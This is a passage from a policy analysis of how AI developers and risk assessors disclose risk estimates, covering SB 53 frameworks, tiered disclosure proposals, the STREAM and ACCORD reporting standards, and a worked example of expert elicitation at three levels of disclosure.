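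Members of Congress have asked Anthropic for information by letter. After the company disclosed three security incidents involving its models, Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up listing questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but Casar still wanted to know which models, period and types of test these covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. But if only 1,000 of those runs gave a model any opportunity to cause such an incident, the relevant rate would be about one in 333. Without answers to Casar's questions, an analyst can't use the count as an input to a risk model.

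A developer's choice of framework can also limit what a regulator enforces, because SB 53 holds the developer to the framework it publishes under that law. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI legislation, objected that the new framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason not to fix test procedures in law when tests become outdated within months. It also means that Anthropic provides much of the detail in its Risk Reports voluntarily and could choose to provide less.

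### Commercial secrecy and its critics

*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the heavy redactions of METR's November work. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's findings. But he argued that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

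The safety argument is plausible for details of training methods. But the company also has a commercial interest in making the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which reason decided a particular case. METR says the public now has to trust its judgement more than it should on such an important question. A reader can reasonably trust METR more than Anthropic, because METR publicly contradicted the company's August report. But METR depends on developers for access, and they can refuse it next time.

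Companies also have a legal reason to describe risks in words rather than numbers. If a developer publishes a 2% chance of a catastrophe and one occurs, the victims' lawyers will cite the figure as proof that the company knew of the risk. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects honest mistakes, but it would not stop someone from using an accurate estimate against the company in another lawsuit. Numbers are also easier to attack than words, as Rasmussen's team found with its square-root method.

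Anthropic doesn't have to state risk levels only in words to keep its training methods secret. It could publish the range of probabilities its staff attach to "very unlikely", and how much they disagree, without helping a competitor build a model. Outsiders still couldn't check the confidential evidence, but they could see whether the company's claims support its conclusion.

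## Proposed standards for disclosure and the reasons for withholding

The laws on AI risk reports let developers withhold most of the working papers that support an estimate. Researchers have proposed fuller standards, some for what a team should record and others for who should be able to read it.

### Tiers, assumption logs and safe harbours

The broadest proposals come from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, which Jackson and colleagues wrote up in 2026. Participants supported tiered disclosure, in which anyone could read the main findings and trusted technical bodies would also get detailed scenarios, parameter values and parts of the model's structure. Software companies face a similar choice when someone finds a security flaw, because a warning helps users protect themselves but a full description may help attackers before the flaw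 is fixed.

Some participants also wanted to share different threat models with different audiences, depending on each audience's legal mandate or security clearance. But if the regulator and the public read separately written models, outsiders can't tell whether the public one is a fair summary. A team could avoid this by preparing one complete file and deriving every other version from it, marking each gap where it removed something.

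Jackson and colleagues also recommend structured disclosure of a model's assumptions and evidence. In assumption tracking, a team lists the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and its confidence in them, so that it can see when new information undermines one. For SaferAI's ransomware model, the team might record the assumption that 30% of victims pay, cite the source, rate confidence as low because another survey found 56%, and commit to a review when new payment figures come out.

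The participants generally agreed that teams should update a risk model when the evidence changes substantially, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates. This makes sense because AI changes quickly, but it lets the team decide what counts as substantial. A team that likes its reassuring estimate could dismiss each change as too small, so a deadline for the next review would still be useful. Outsiders also can't monitor every assumption. For example, logs of how customers use an AI model would show whether criminals are trying a particular method, but the developer holds those logs.

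Jackson and colleagues want a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who meet certain conditions, to cover good-faith reports of risk. A developer that discloses a route to harm before anyone has a defence may face lawsuits and bad publicity that a silent competitor avoids, so it has a reason to say nothing.

The proposals to protect companies that publish risk estimates don't specify what the protection would cover. If it covered everything in a report, a company could announce a danger, do nothing about it and escape liability. A narrower version could stop a court from treating the published estimate as an admission, while leaving the company liable for what it did next. Victims would then have to prove from other evidence that the company knew of the danger. That may be acceptable if the company would otherwise have published nothing.

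The participants also wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to help organisations share information. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. But NASA is a government agency, so the example supports separating the body that collects reports from the one that punishes more than it supports placing that body outside government.

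### A workbook for recording reasons

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, concentrate on what assessors should write down. They provide a spreadsheet workbook, still in early testing when they described it, that guides a team through possible harms from an AI system. For each pathway to harm, the team must record:

- the feature of the AI system that starts the chain, and the main steps that follow;
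- the key assumptions and the reasons for them;
- the quality and relevance of the evidence;
- known uncertainties and possible biases;
- the estimated severity and likelihood of the relevant steps;
- how much the result changes if a critical assumption changes;
- the kind of damage to society, and the reasons for expecting the risk to spread or interact with others.

The assessors choose from six bands of severity and nine of likelihood. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would suggest false precision. The drawback is that estimates of 10% and 50% fall in the same likelihood band, while 9% and 10% fall in different ones. The top band runs from even odds (50%) down to odds of one to ten (about 9.1%).

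The workbook produces three documents. The report card shows the highest risk level for each group of features and for the whole system. The tallied risk matrix counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. The output log records every completed scenario with its rationale and a date.

Someone who reads only the report card could miss an accumulation of risks. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same kind of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 1 in 100. The report card would show the same highest risk level as it would for a single such scenario, but the matrix would show all ten.

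When a team does an assessment, its members first make independent estimates. If these differ widely, they compare their reasoning, and the team keeps the highest estimate remaining after the discussion. This rule is meant to prevent underestimation, but it also makes the result depend on team size. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of choosing too high a band, and discussion does not correct the error. A team of three will then report too high a band 49% of the time (1 − 0.8^3), and a team of ten 89% (1 − 0.8^10).

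An outsider could correct for this using each assessor's first and final estimates, but the required records don't include them. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results may not be perfectly reproducible, and put more weight on exposing the reasoning to criticism. Critics could assess that reasoning more easily if they could see which estimate each argument led to.

### STREAM and the tests behind an estimate

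Developers often support their claims about risk with benchmark scores. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmark results, having consulted 23 experts to develop it. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities.

Under STREAM, a developer states which threat a test relates to and what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It gives an example question and answer, the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact version of the AI model, and any safeguards that were active. It also reports the uncertainty in the score and either compares the score with human performance or explains why it can't. It describes what evidence would overturn its conclusion and any notable disagreements about how to interpret the results.

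Such details can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI, for example, turned the multiple-choice questions in a biology benchmark called ProtocolQA into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 62.5% on average in the multiple-choice version. It might score only 50% in the open-ended version, and a reader who didn't know about the change could think a new model was less capable than an old one.

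STREAM covers only one kind of input to a PRA, test results. A developer could report a test perfectly and still say nothing about how many people would attempt an attack or how likely they would be to succeed. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that STREAM is a standard for reporting, not for the quality of the test or of the conclusions about risk. Even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test on a private version of a model.

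One proposal for sensitive details is a simple form of tiered disclosure. The developer leaves the details out of the public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement of what it saw and whether it was satisfied. Several companies already take part of this approach by sharing many details of their tests with specific outside organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM.

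### What health researchers report about expert panels

Medical researchers have dealt with badly documented expert panels for much longer. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, by Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), provides a 35-item checklist for studies in which a panel tries to reach agreement, including Delphi studies. The items cover how the organisers chose the panel, presented the questions and processed the answers, what evidence the panellists saw, and what the organisers changed or removed during the study.

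Gattrell and colleagues used a Delphi study to choose the checklist items, and their results show why readers need the figures for each round. Each item needed support from at least 80% of the panel in two rounds. One item, about the role of patients and the public, failed with 87.5%, 73.1% and then 76%. The steering committee unanimously restored it because patients are essential to some kinds of study. Anyone who read only the final checklist would assume that the panel had approved all 35 items, but Gattrell and colleagues published the votes and explained the decision.

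ACCORD has no item for reporting individual answers, so researchers can comply by giving only summary statistics such as means, medians or ranges. A summary is enough when the question is whether 80% of a panel agreed, but not when an assessment multiplies several estimates. The NRC's guidance on nuclear waste comes closer to what such an assessment needs because it requires a record of each expert's judgements.

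In health economics, *Reporting Guidelines for the Use of Expert Judgement in Model-Based Economic Evaluations* (Iglesias, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) has one list of 16 criteria for studies that elicit numbers for an economic model and another of 11 for Delphi studies that collect opinions. SaferAI's ransomware study used a Delphi format, but it did so to produce numbers for a model, so the longer list would suit it better. A task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, has since published *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024).

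AI researchers would have to adapt these documents. Gattrell and colleagues intended ACCORD only for health, although *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* suggests it may also help in related fields such as the social sciences. The table compares ACCORD with the three AI proposals. "Not listed" means the main recommendations or checklist have no specific entry for that layer.

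| Layer | Jackson and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Gattrell and colleagues (ACCORD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model structure | Often useful to share; some parts only for trusted bodies | Steps from AI system to harm | The threat that the test relates to | Not listed |
| Question wording | Not listed | Standard scales for severity and likelihood | One example test question | How organisers presented each question; full questionnaire if possible |
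| Evidence shown | Evidence for each assumption | Its quality and relevance | Test methods and results | How organisers summarised it and whether panellists saw it |
| Raw estimates | Not listed | The team's estimates for each step | Not applicable | Summaries only |
| Rationales | Assumptions and confidence in them | Required for every scenario | Link between results and conclusions; disagreements | Whether panellists could explain their answers |
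| Exclusions | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Items changed or removed; response rates |
| Aggregation rule | A topic for research | Fixed: the highest remaining estimate | Scoring method | How organisers processed answers and defined consensus |
| Fitted distributions | Parameter values for trusted bodies | Bands instead of distributions | Uncertainty in test scores | Not listed |
| Code | Not listed | Public workbook, with its version | Not listed | Not listed |
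| Outputs | Main findings for a wide audience | Report card, matrix and log | Conclusions about capability or risk | Final results |

None of the four documents has an item for reporting each expert's answers, linked across the steps. An AI team could follow all four and still leave outsiders unable to do the kind of re-analysis that singled out ground-motion expert 5 in the Livermore earthquake study.

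### Structure or parameter values

Some workshop participants argued that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its parameter values, because the values may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. The ransomware model's estimate that an attack costs a small firm $815,000 is of little use to a hospital, but the hospital can reuse the model's four factors and enter its own costs.

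Readers also need to see the model's structure so they can find a missing pathway or a formula that largely fixes the answer in advance. For example, anyone who knew the 10% rule in the AI 2027 timelines forecast could work out, without seeing any estimate of the required horizon, that the horizon would hardly affect the date.

Some decisions depend only on a model's structure. In a model that multiplies four factors, a safeguard that halves any one of them halves the total, whatever the values are. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different totals and still give the same answer about which safeguards work best, which is often what a developer or regulator wants to know.

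Readers given only the premises of a risk argument, without the probabilities, can learn what it is about but not how likely its supporters think the danger is. Reviewers of Carlsmith's six premises gave estimates of the overall risk ranging from one in five million to more than 77%. A regulator who wants to enforce a limit, such as a 1% annual chance of a specified loss, also needs the probabilities.

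Values can also expose errors in other layers. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the ambiguous question about ransoms because the language models' answers were far below the human experts', while the risk model's structure showed no sign of the problem.

The workshop's distinction also leaves out individual experts' answers. A parameter value, the number that goes into the model, may combine many people's estimates. If a team has already published an average of 0.5 for some step, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that one expert said 0.4 and another 0.6. But an outsider can use the separate answers to check whether the result depends on one expert, or whether a different aggregation rule would change it. Safety is therefore a weak reason to withhold individual answers once the average is public. The experts' privacy is a better reason, although pseudonyms partly protect it.

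The participants who favour structure are right that it suits readers who want to look for gaps, build their own model or put the questions to a new panel, but rerunning, re-analysing or validating an assessment requires numbers.

### Which layers could help an attacker

The danger of publishing a layer depends on what it adds to public knowledge. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, already describes the usual steps of a cyberattack, so a general list of those steps reveals little. If assessors discover a new route to mass harm, however, the structure, meaning the list of steps, may be the most dangerous part of the assessment, while a value such as a probability of 0.4 for one step may be harmless.

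Publishing values can be dangerous when they describe a particular defence, such as how often a named company's filter fails, or when comparing them would reveal the weakest target. Rationales and evidence need the most careful reading before release, because a specialist who explains a high estimate may describe the weakness that led to it. Teams can often publish a less detailed version, for example by writing that an attacker "gains access" without saying how, or by giving a range instead of an exact failure rate.

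An attacker would hardly ever benefit from details such as the aggregation rule, the number of excluded answers, the type of fitted curve, the software versions or the random seed. The simulation code is also usually harmless to publish if the team keeps the sensitive inputs in a separate file. A developer that withholds any of these on safety grounds should have to explain the danger.

McCaslin and colleagues let developers decide what is too dangerous to publish, with the third party's statement as a safeguard. This is practical because developers know the material best, but they may also want to hide commercially valuable information. Touzet and colleagues say it is unresolved who should build the models, who should audit them and how to share the results. They describe one possible arrangement, in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare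 the results with limits set in advance.

The auditors in that arrangement could also review the redactions. They should not sell other services to the developer, since the workshop participants thought that no organisation should both support a developer and audit it. For each redacted passage, the auditors could assess whether publishing it would help a criminal or only a competitor. If it would help only a competitor, the public version should label the redaction as commercial.

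The risk of a leak also grows with the number of vetted researchers. If each of 50 people had a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. For a few exceptionally dangerous details, even five readers may be too many. A leak of recovery cost estimates would do little harm, so a team could share them with many more researchers.

### One estimate at three levels of disclosure

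Suppose an assessment includes a factor that could not help any attacker, such as how long a cyberattack disrupts a small firm. The team asks five experts, "For how many working days does the attack disrupt the firm?" They answer 4, 5, 6, 8 and 27. The team multiplies the mean, 10 days, by $20,000 a day to get a cost of $200,000 per attack.

| | Public | Vetted researcher | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
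| Receives | Exact question, number of experts, mean and median, aggregation rule, cost per day, result | The same, plus all five answers under pseudonyms, linked to the experts' other answers; edited rationales; code | The same, plus names, employers, full rationales and the confidential insurance records that the experts saw |
| Can do | Check the multiplication; put the question to a new panel; compare the mean with published figures | Rerun and re-analysis | Check for conflicts of interest; validate the estimate against the insurance records |
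| Can't do | See who raised the mean, or why | See whether that expert had an interest in the result | Be sure that a different panel would agree, without asking one |

The public can learn about individual answers from the summary. Five answers with a mean of 10 days add up to 50 days. If the median is 6, the three lowest add up to at most 18, so the other two add up to at least 32, and at least one expert must have said 16 days or more. Readers might also notice that "disrupt" is vague.

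The researcher can confirm this suspicion from the rationales. Four experts counted the days until the firm reopened, while the fifth counted the days until it had replaced every computer. Without the fifth answer, the mean is 5.75 days and the damage is $115,000. If the researcher keeps all five answers and uses the median, the damage is $120,000. Both results are far below the published $200,000.

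The regulator may discover that the fifth expert works for a company that sells recovery services. This doesn't prove bias, since the misunderstanding could explain the answer. The insurance records are more useful. If they show that similar firms reopened after an average of seven days, the damage is $140,000. In that case, the published figure was too high, but removing the fifth answer lowered it too far.

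Since this factor is harmless, the team could publish the pseudonymous answers if nobody could identify the experts from them. It should choose the level of disclosure for each factor separately, so that one dangerous step doesn't lead it to withhold the answers about all the others. The researcher and the regulator also need permission to publish their corrected figures, even if the insurance records stay confidential. Otherwise the public will keep using the $200,000 figure after two other groups have found it wrong.
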